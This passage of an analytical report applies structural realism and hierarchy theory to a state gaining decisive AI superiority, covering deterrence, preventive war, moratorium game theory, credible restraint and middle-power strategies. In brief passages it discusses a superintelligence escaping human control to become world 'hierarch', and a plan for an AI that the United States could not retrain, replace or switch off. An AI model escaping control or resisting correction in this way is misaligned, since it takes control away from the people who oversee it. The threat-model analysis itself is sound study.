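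Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects objections from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. AI improves gradually, so the leader could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a crisis. The threatening state may fear retaliation or expect to catch up by stealing the leader's models. The leader may think the threat is a bluff or find ways to continue despite the damage. Delaney's best counterargument to the first objection is that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusions into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down its aircraft, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew that none would.

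Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming that the United States leads and China is the state that feels threatened:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will take hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

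Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which Delaney takes as the chance that the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe will hold back AI. The same figures also imply a roughly one-in-six chance of a serious confrontation in which neither side has given way, because China acts in 42 percent of cases (70 percent of 60 percent) and the United States does not back down in two-fifths of those. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds them reasonable should regard the standoff as much less stable than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

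### Reasons for and against expecting preventive war

If threats fail, the threatened state has to decide whether to fight, knowing that nobody could hold the leader to a promise of restraint once it had decisive superiority.

Suppose Brenn values its independence at 100 and has a 50 percent chance of preserving it by attacking Aldmar now, but would lose 20 in the war. Attacking is worth 50 minus 20, or 30. If Brenn expects life under Aldmar's domination to be worth only 20, it should attack. But if the war also has a 10 percent chance of turning nuclear, which would add a loss of 500, the value of attacking drops to minus 20 and Brenn does better to submit. With the same fear of domination, Brenn could therefore attack or submit, depending mostly on how likely it thinks the war is to escalate.

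Rendall and colleagues consider whether a state would start a preventive war over AI, and give several reasons to doubt it. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.

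However, states have often fought because they feared a rival's growing power. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage in AI. They think this is most likely if the rival is visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

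The history of nuclear programmes mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest, the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969, Soviet officials considered striking China's nuclear sites but did not do so.

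But one Chinese bomb did not threaten the survival of the United States, which already had thousands, whereas decisive AI superiority would by definition threaten every other state. The nuclear record therefore shows that governments are very reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed state over a programme that would merely weaken their position. It is less useful for predicting what they would do if they thought the alternative was permanent subjection.

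Disbelief is probably the least reliable of the restraints on war that Rendall and colleagues list. An alarming demonstration could end it suddenly, when very little time remained. A government that had taken the danger seriously for years would at least have had time to consider milder responses than war.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Much of this depends on whether AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Fearon argues that it very probably couldn't. If he is right, no state would gain decisive superiority over another nuclear power, and rivals would have much less reason to attack early.

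Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of the United States'. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now it doesn't, and the enormous American advantages in money, soldiers and warheads have not even made it stop developing weapons. Fearon expects an advantage based on AI to have similar limits. It might help a state win battles, but it would not make invading a nuclear power safe.

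To escape this, the leader would have to destroy or intercept practically every weapon. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and each one has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead, the chance that at least one survives is still about one in four. The leader could not rehearse such an attack realistically, and its simulations would rest on assumptions it could not check.

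The rival could also make the task harder by using decoys, keeping its command systems off computer networks, and choosing between plans at random, since no AI can predict a coin toss it cannot observe. Fearon points out that even a state without advanced AI has many such options.

Multiplying separate probabilities would be the wrong method if the warheads shared a weakness, because a single failure in the system that controls them could disable all 300 at once. This is one reason the isolation of command systems matters so much to Fearon's argument.

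Fearon objects more generally to debates in which AI can do anything that the laws of physics allow, because such an AI could defeat any proposed defence, leaving nothing to discuss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think that disarmament is likely. Fearon has the better argument about any AI whose abilities we can describe, but the uncertainty about superintelligence remains.

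Governments must also believe Fearon's argument for it to reduce the danger of war. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, emphasises that leaders act on what they think AI can do. If Chinese leaders believed, even wrongly, that the United States was about to neutralise their arsenal, they might attack to prevent it.

If nuclear deterrents survive, the eight other states with nuclear weapons could refuse an AI leader's demands on matters of survival, though perhaps not on trade or distant disputes. The remaining 184 members of the United Nations could not refuse unless a nuclear power protected them. Structural realists would then expect the nuclear powers to enlarge and disperse their arsenals, and some of the other states to seek nuclear weapons, since these would be a cheaper way to counter the leader than building an equal AI industry.

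### A moratorium based on self-interest

States could also avoid the problem by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Structural realists usually doubt such agreements, because each side gains if it cheats while the other complies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that self-interested states might stop anyway if they feared losing control of the technology enough.

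In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to develop superintelligence first, but a state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which causes a catastrophe for both states. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, and how uncertain the technology is. The model sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to it.

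Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82 percent, but accepts the 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. By the paper's formulas, racing stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state that expects its rival to race pauses only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

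The results change when one state is ahead. In the right-hand column below, the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice.

| Harm from catastrophe (safe win = 1) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
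| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes "worlds". In Preemption, both race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. In Subversion, the leader can be careful, but the follower takes the risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

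This complicates the usual realist preference for balance. When the harm is 5, unequal states both stop, while evenly matched states might still race because neither trusts the other. When the harm is 2, the weaker state is the one that is hard to restrain, so slowing the leader would not be enough.

The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often nearer 5 percent, but Roussel and colleagues chose a higher figure to include other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, evenly matched states would begin to consider a pause when the harm reached about 2.9 instead of 1.6. They would pause without needing to trust each other at about 5.2 instead of 8.9, because in this model a safer race also gives less of a head start.

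For a realist, the more serious limitation is that the states in the model cannot attack or sabotage each other. Adding those options might make a moratorium more attractive, since racing could start a war. It might also make one less necessary, if each state relied on its ability to disable the other's project. The model also leaves out third countries, and its states cannot change their minds after the first decision.

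Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are better evidence of worry among scientists and voters than of what governments would give up. President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

### After the lead is decisive

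Once no coalition could deter the leader, Waltz's theory no longer predicts balancing in the ordinary sense. A state that wants to survive should instead give up whatever the leader demands and avoid provoking it, much as Czechoslovakia gave way to Germany in March 1939.

Even so, the theory predicts that other states would keep looking for a counterweight. They would still have no guarantee of their safety, because the leading state could change its policy or its government. They might hide weapons, steal technology, encourage disputes inside the leading state, or wait for it to exhaust itself.

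Germany did much of this after its defeat in 1918. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks and military aircraft. Germany signed because it could not continue the war, but in the 1920s it secretly trained pilots and tested tanks in the Soviet Union. Germany detested the Soviet government, but both countries were isolated and had reason to want a counterweight to the victors of the war.

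*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to stop every other AI programme by threats or force. Some of them hope that force won't be necessary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, expects the United States to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits once China knows that it has lost. Structural realists would expect China to accept, but to treat the agreement as a truce and break it if it ever safely could, whatever assurances the United States gave. A state with decisive AI superiority might be much harder to deceive, though.

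Observers could test this prediction only if the leader became distracted or lost part of its advantage. Structural realism would have been right about other states' motives if they then began to rearm or form alliances, and wrong if they continued to obey when they no longer had to.

### Whether preponderance would end anarchy

Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and cite a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello on AI and global hegemony. The claim is understandable, since a state that could make every other state obey would seem to rule the world.

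By Waltz's definitions, however, superiority alone would not end anarchy. He writes that wars between states can settle only who is stronger for the time being, not who has a right to rule. Relations of authority exist within countries, but only relations of strength exist between them (p. 112). In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz also distinguishes changes *of* the international system, which would make existing theories obsolete, from changes *in* it, such as a new weapon or a different number of great powers. A fall from two great powers to one is therefore a change *in* the system.

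One objection is that Waltz applies a stricter standard for hierarchy to international politics than to domestic politics. Many people obey their own government mainly because they fear the police, yet he would still call their country a hierarchy. It is unclear why a worldwide dictatorship should not count as a hierarchy if a domestic one does.

Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers who regard orders as binding, since one person cannot frighten a whole country alone. A state that coerced the rest of the world would need similar cooperation from foreign governments, or a very large occupation. AI could reduce this need for cooperation. If machines did the surveillance and fighting, the leading state could control others for a long time even if nobody abroad, and few people at home, accepted its right to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make such a regime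 unshakable.

Other states would still respond differently to durable coercion than to authority. States that accept a ruler's right to command have little reason to look for a way out, while states that obey only out of fear will keep looking for one. It is therefore more useful to reserve "hierarchy" for authority and say that anarchy could end in either hierarchy or durable coercion.

In one, other states would come to accept the leader's commands as binding, even when it could not detect or punish disobedience. They would also stop preparing to defend themselves. Waltz distinguishes states from the citizens of a country by their need to make such preparations (p. 104). In the other, the leader would abolish the other states and govern their people directly, as Qin did in 221 BCE. There would then be no international system, and so no international anarchy, though the new subjects might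 rebel, as Qin's did.

Tinnirello, and Rendall and colleagues, are right that a decisive AI advantage could lead to hierarchy, because its holder could try to establish a world government and nobody could stop it. But unless it established one, the system would still be anarchy with one overwhelmingly strong member.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that a superintelligent AI might escape human control and become the "hierarch" itself. Under the definitions used here, such an AI would have overwhelming strength but no authority, unless people came to accept its commands as binding. It would also challenge structural realism more fundamentally than any dominant state would. Waltz thought a theory centred on states would fail only if other actors came to rival the great powers, and an AI that could defeat all of them would meet that condition.

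## Hierarchy theory's predictions for decisive AI superiority

Structural realists expect a decisive lead in AI to frighten nearly every other state, because nobody can hold the leading state to a promise. David Lake's theory implies more varied responses. In his theory, states obey a dominant state in exchange for protection, and they differ in how much protection they need and how far they trust the state offering it. Lake had military bases and currencies in mind, so predictions about AI have to be derived from the terms on which states trade obedience for protection.

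### Which states would accept the leader's authority

Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that Brenn values its independence at 100 but has a 50 percent chance of losing everything if it stands alone, because its neighbour Corrin may conquer it. Standing alone is then worth 50. Aldmar, the leader in AI, offers protection in return for obedience in some matters. Accepting would leave Brenn with 70 if Aldmar keeps its word and with nothing if Aldmar betrays it. If the chance of betrayal is *p*, accepting is worth 70 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 50 only when *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent.

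Changing Brenn's situation changes how much trust it needs:

| Brenn's situation | Value of standing alone | Value of subordination if Aldmar keeps its word | Brenn accepts if the chance of betrayal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrin has a 50 percent chance of conquering it | 50 | 70 | 29 percent |
| Corrin has a 20 percent chance | 80 | 70 | Brenn never accepts |
| Corrin has an 80 percent chance | 20 | 70 | 71 percent |
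| 50 percent chance, but Brenn already shares bases and a command with Aldmar, so it has less left to give up | 50 | 85 | 41 percent |

Brenn would accept even a protector it thought more likely than not to betray it if Corrin is very dangerous, but would turn down a perfectly honest one if Corrin is weak. Estonia, which borders Russia, should therefore accept much more direction from an American AI leader than Brazil, which has no comparably dangerous neighbour. Walt (2026) similarly argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* that weaker states will put up with pressure from the United States today if they depend heavily on its market or face greater threats from someone else.

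Advice to governments is similar. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. Chatham House thinks alignment can suit states that face acute threats, lack technical capacity or already have strong ties to a superpower. Lake's theory also includes two of these conditions, outside threats and existing ties.

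The effect of trust distinguishes the theories better than the effect of outside threats, because realists can also explain why a threatened state seeks a strong friend. Lake's theory predicts that two states in equal danger will respond differently if one has better reason to trust the leader. Waltz's theory gives trust little role, although Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat version allows for it by counting apparent intentions as part of a threat.

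### What the two sides would give up

Hierarchy theory predicts that states that accept protection will specialise. The subordinate states that Lake studied spent less of their income on defence. Under an AI leader's protection, Brenn might similarly stop developing its own military AI and missile defences and concentrate on chipmaking machinery or drug trials.

Specialising also makes betrayal more damaging, because Brenn would lose the skills it needs to stand alone, so it should want firmer assurances before it begins. Suppose that in the original example Brenn puts the chance of betrayal at 40 percent. Accepting is then worth 42, less than standing alone, so Brenn refuses. If Aldmar agrees to limits that cut the chance to 20 percent, accepting is worth 56 and Brenn accepts.

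Brenn must be able to see these limits. For example, Aldmar could keep some of its AI chips in data centres on Brenn's territory, where Brenn could seize them.

Aldmar should accept limits as long as Brenn's obedience is worth more to it than what the limits take away. If the obedience is worth 15 to Aldmar and the limits take away 10, Aldmar gains 5 overall. On this reasoning, a state with decisive superiority would have to bind itself more tightly than earlier dominant states did.

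### When force becomes cheaper than consent

The calculation changes if Aldmar can get the same obedience by force. Suppose force once meant spending 12 on garrisons and informers for a net gain of only 3, so bargaining was the better choice. If AI systems can do the watching and fighting for 4, the net gain from force rises to 11, and Aldmar has no reason to offer Brenn anything.

Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, weighs the damage a partner might do against the cost of governing it. In the earlier example, where misbehaviour would do 10 units of damage, an alliance had the lowest total cost. If AI cut governance costs to an eighth, the total would fall from 4 to about 3.1 for the alliance, from 4.5 to 1.9 for the protectorate and from 8.5 to 1.5 for the informal empire. Lake's theory would then predict an informal empire, because its total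 would be the lowest. If that empire rested on force, the dominant state would have control without authority.

Easy coercion does not always lead to empire. A very advanced leading state may also have less to lose from a partner's misbehaviour, since it no longer needs the partner's soldiers or factories. If the possible damage also fell to an eighth, all the totals would shrink in proportion and the alliance would again be the best choice. Aldmar might ignore Brenn in most matters.

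The exception is AI itself, because a small country that built a rival system could severely damage the leader's position. Aldmar might therefore leave Brenn's taxes and schools alone but control its data centres completely.

Coercion may also remain difficult, especially against states with nuclear weapons. People who work out of fear can do their jobs badly without anyone noticing, so a leading state that needed foreign engineers would have reason to keep them willing to work. That reason would weaken as machines took over their work.

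### When the leader is the threat

In the example, Brenn needs protection from Corrin. Now suppose that the 50 percent chance of losing everything comes from Aldmar, which has hinted that it may attack states outside its protection. The calculation does not change, so Brenn still accepts if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 2 in 7, and an observer would see the same treaty. But the bargain would be coercion, because Brenn would be making concessions to Aldmar to avoid being attacked by it. Aldmar could also demand more by making the threat worse.

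Decisive superiority pushes relations in this direction. If Aldmar could defeat all the other states, it could easily protect Brenn from Corrin. But once Aldmar had disarmed Corrin, Brenn would no longer need that protection, and the main military danger left would be Aldmar itself. Aldmar could still offer protection against terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, or against AI systems that escape control. This protection could support real authority, though probably over fewer matters than protection from invasion did.

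Trust would also stop affecting the decision. Brenn has reason to be cautious about subordination only if accepting exposes it to Aldmar more than refusing does. If Aldmar can crush Brenn just as easily either way, and is equally likely to, accepting is worth 70 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 50 × (1 − *p*). Accepting is then better however little Brenn trusts Aldmar. Nearly every state might then sign up with the leader, and we could infer almost nothing from this about whether they accepted its right to command.

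Rule that begins as coercion can gain authority. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1985 that European governments began much like protection rackets, charging people for protection from dangers, some of which the governments had created. Many of these governments later acquired authority. They needed their subjects' taxes and military service, and they often had to bargain for both. A leading state whose machines supplied its wealth and did its fighting would be under less pressure to turn coercion into authority.

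Walt thinks the United States has already become a "predatory hegemon", a dominant state that tries to take the larger share from allies as well as rivals. Danish military intelligence warned in December 2025 that Washington no longer ruled out using force even against allies. If other governments share that view, they will think betrayal more likely than they would have ten years ago. Walt expects predation to fail in the long run because other great powers give weaker states ways to depend less on the United States. If the United States gained decisive AI superiority, other great powers could no longer offer those alternatives.

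### Promises that the leader would pay for breaking

Whether authority could survive a decisive lead depends largely on whether the leader can make credible promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study this problem for the United States. They worry mainly that a rival such as China might start a preventive war because it feared "trampling", their term for the United States using a decisive advantage to destroy the rival's sovereignty. China has reason for concern if Delaney is right that it would probably expect near-total disempowerment. The United States might reduce the danger by committing now to restraint later.

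Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. What they call the power shift problem is that a penalty which looks large today may be trivial to a state made vastly richer and stronger by AI. The type shift problem is that intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because the old ones find that they enjoy dominance. They divide the available measures into five classes:

| Class of measure | How it works | Main objection |
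|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The leader suffers a penalty, such as a ruined reputation, if it breaks its promise | The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk costs | The leader pays something now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too, since it has more to gain from avoiding a war now |
| Instalment costs | The leader makes payments in future, whatever it does | The payments give it no reason to hold back once it is dominant |
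| Reducible costs | The leader hands something over and recovers it by behaving well | Nobody knows how much would be enough |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The leader makes domination very difficult or impossible for itself | Others could hardly rule out hidden or later systems that lack the restriction |

The formal model shows how demanding the first class is. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, a penalty of 90 for breaking a promise of restraint doesn't deter it. The leader will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and then break it. If the penalty is 100 or more, both restrained and aggressive leaders make the promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to find out which kind it faces.

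Ordinary penalties are unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a state only if it will still need something from them.

Patell and Guest list measures that the United States could begin soon. It could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons. Congress could also demand a larger say before the United States attacks anyone, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few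 hours, so that definition could exclude it. Several of these measures could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

The more ambitious mechanisms are also more speculative. In an escrow arrangement, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked another state. But chips that seem valuable now might matter little to a superintelligent economy, and the United States might be able to seize them while attacking its victim. Patell and Guest even consider holding historical artefacts in escrow, which AI would not make more plentiful.

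"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the arsenal and if their owner could not fake an attack to trigger them. A weapon that shuts down outside a fixed area is easier to trust, since it only has to detect its own location. A third mechanism would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this, because UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. However, a false alarm could disarm the United States even if it had not attacked.

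Patell and Guest concede that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to trample them. The earlier example of preventive war supports them. There, attacking was worth 30 to Brenn, independence 100 and life under domination 20. Brenn should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance that waiting will lead to domination is above 87.5 percent. A modest assurance that lowered its estimate from 95 to 85 percent would prevent the war.

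But preventing a war is much easier than winning consent. A state may decide not to attack even if it sees an 85 percent chance of being dominated, but in the subordination example, Brenn would accept Aldmar's authority only if the chance of betrayal was below 29 percent. Measures that succeed by Patell and Guest's standard could therefore be far too weak to win the consent that Lake's bargain requires.

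### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. Mazarr also calls for better intelligence about rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and, above all, resilience. This includes hardening and dispersing data centres and protecting power grids and other essential systems. The aim is to leave each side able to retaliate, so that neither could expect to gain from a sudden attack.

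The promises are the weakest part, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Resilience is more likely to work because it does not depend on trust. If weaker states could also make themselves hard to coerce, the leader would still need their consent, which is the condition for Lake's bargain.

However, hiding and dispersing AI systems would make other commitments harder to check. Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees work only if rivals believe that the United States has no secret systems, and a country that had concealed its data centres could not easily convince them of this.

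Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, without any moment when one state can impose its will. If that is right, the plan may well keep the peace, but mainly because no state gains decisive superiority. If progress is sudden, a state could lose its ability to retaliate before it has finished protecting that ability. Mazarr accepts that a single threshold, if one appeared, could change how both governments behave.

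### A superintelligence that refuses to conquer

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but little chance of leading it. In the first stage, they would help the United States compete with China and demand continued access to the best AI in return. They would build data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and keep any nuclear weapons they have. If the United States cut off their access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres so they could destroy the centres if the United States broke the deal.

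In the second stage, they would insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush other states. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, and would lose only the ability to conquer, which, on the optimistic view, they don't much want. In exchange, other countries would cooperate economically and leave American data centres alone.

Forethought itself raises the main objection. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or send soldiers to destroy it. That means permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Americans might reasonably consider insane. Other governments would also have to verify both how developers had trained the AI and who would win if the American government fought it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

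Patell and Guest identify further problems with foreclosure guarantees. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. An AI that would never plan an invasion might still invent a material or a drug that someone else turned into a weapon. It would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. A method that locked in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a bad principle just as firmly.

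If the plan worked, it would solve the problem of trust by creating a third party that could make the strongest state keep its promises, which no one can do under anarchy. Everyone would then depend on the AI's good behaviour. The other states would have exchanged one overwhelmingly strong power for another, presumably because they thought the new one was less likely to betray them.

The middle powers' bargaining position also weakens the longer they wait, as Forethought acknowledges. They can threaten to side with China only while China is a serious competitor, yet the plan has them help the United States beat it. Rhodes made this mistake when it helped Rome defeat Macedon and the Seleucids, which left it with no other power to turn to. Middle powers would need to secure binding limits on the United States before it wins. Washington would then have less power to resist their demands, but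 it would also find it harder to prove that it would keep its word.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025) gives the bleakest account of a middle power's position, the "Vassal's Wager". In this wager, a middle power allies with one superpower in the hope that its patron will win the race to superintelligence.

The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rivals, and then respects its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally would have no recourse if it did not. The paper considers two sources of leverage for the ally and finds both weak. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment that AI developers need, but superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to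 use them, but they would have trouble defining exactly what would trigger their use, and carrying out the threat would lead to their own destruction.

Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of being first, an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding a great war and a 70 percent chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The alliance then works out for the middle power only about 27 percent of the time. But a war or a loss of control would probably ruin neutral states too, so this low figure doesn't show that the middle power should refuse the alliance. Without those two dangers, the ally's chance of keeping its sovereignty is 42 percent (60 percent of 70 percent), assuming a victorious rival would not respect it. Neutrality is better only if whichever state wins would have more than a 42 percent chance of respecting a neutral state's sovereignty.

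The follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, recommends that middle powers instead make a binding agreement among themselves to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. Such an agreement would avoid the wager, but its members would need enough combined leverage to stop states that none of them could stop alone.

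The argument is hard to rebut if the patron gains decisive superiority and cannot bind itself. It is less persuasive as a description of alliances before that point. Chatham House points out that the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions from the United States, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". A patron that needs its ally's money has a reason to treat it well. Lake's theory and the Vassal's Wager are compatible, since the bargain may be fair when the two sides make it and become unenforceable later.

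### Observations that would separate the theories

Many facts that look relevant would not show whether the leader has authority over other states. Contracts to buy its chips or models can reflect dependence without authority, as can the bases and trade links that Lake counted. Public praise is no better as evidence, because a predatory leader demands it, and low defence spending may mean only that a state has given up on competing.

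If the leader could easily coerce other states, both theories would predict that those states obey when the leader is watching. Hierarchy theorists would need to say in advance how difficult coercion must be for their bargain to hold. Otherwise they could explain loyal behaviour as authority and disloyal behaviour as empire, and no behaviour would count as evidence against their theory.

The most useful evidence would therefore come while the leader still needed other states, or after it had lost part of its advantage. A broken promise would be especially informative, because it can reduce trust in the leader without changing its strength. The theories differ on these observations:

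| Event | Structural realist prediction | Hierarchy theory prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pulls ahead but is not yet dominant | Capable states arm or combine against it, and even its allies look for a counterweight | States with close ties to it and dangerous neighbours stay loyal, while others resist |
| A rich ally could afford its own military AI | It builds one despite the leader's guarantee | It relies on the leader and specialises in something else, as long as it trusts the guarantee |
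| The leader breaks a promise to one follower | Other followers change little, because they had never relied on its promises | Other followers obey less and start to rearm, even though the leader is no stronger |
| The leader punishes a follower for helping an enemy | Other followers worry that they will be next | Other followers approve, and some help |
| The leader gives an unwelcome order that it cannot check | Followers ignore it | Followers mostly carry it out |
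| The leader loses part of its advantage | Followers rearm and look for new partners | Followers keep obeying while the leader can still protect them |

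## How states responded to the American lead in AI in 2025 and 2026

The American lead in AI in 2025 and 2026 fell well short of decisive superiority. Other governments' responses in these years are therefore evidence of how states behave as one of them approaches decisive superiority, but not of how they would behave after one had gained it.

### The size of the lead

The American lead was largest in computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States by October 2026, and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips.

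Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 880,000, less than 4 percent as many.

The American lead in models was much smaller. According to South Korea's science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. For 2024, the Council on Foreign Relations gives 40 for the United States and 15 for China. *US vs China*, an online dashboard that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023.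 But the comparison leaves out any stronger models that American companies had not released.

A country with nearly equal models but a seventh of the computing power is still well behind, because it can run only about a seventh as many copies at once. However, China was ahead in some of the things that turn AI into usable power, and in 2024 it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots.

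### China's attempt to catch up

China responded mainly by trying to build what the United States had. Huawei planned to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. But American export controls kept Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and they were short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

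China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that the country wanted independence as well as computing power. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American export controls. In April 2025 the United States required a licence to sell it to China, then relented that summer. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying it. Waltz would expect this of a state that fears dependence, although the officials may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

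Chinese companies still used American chips where they could get them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records show signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

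Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The United States restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

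Structural realists predicted both the imitation and the illicit acquisition. But China may not have been reacting to American power itself. Before the American export controls, Chinese AI companies were content to buy from Nvidia, so much of Huawei's growth was probably a response to the controls. A less threatening leader with the same lead might have kept China as a customer for longer. This fits Walt's theory that states balance against threats better than Waltz's theory that they balance against power.

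China did not form an anti-American alliance over AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, but the organisation is for technical cooperation and joining it does not commit a state to fight. China could also put pressure on the United States by itself. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and it suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month. The United States would not have had to bargain over these metals if its superiority had been decisive.

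### Sovereign AI programmes

Both structural realists and hierarchy theorists would expect China to resist the United States, so the behaviour of America's allies is a better test of the two theories. Many allies started "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to give a country some control over the AI it uses.

Japan's main programme is Noetra, a venture selected by a government agency, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It is developing models for robots and factories, and plans to have a robotics model around 2030. South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete to build national models. Epoch AI added four Korean models to its list of notable models in the first half of 2026.

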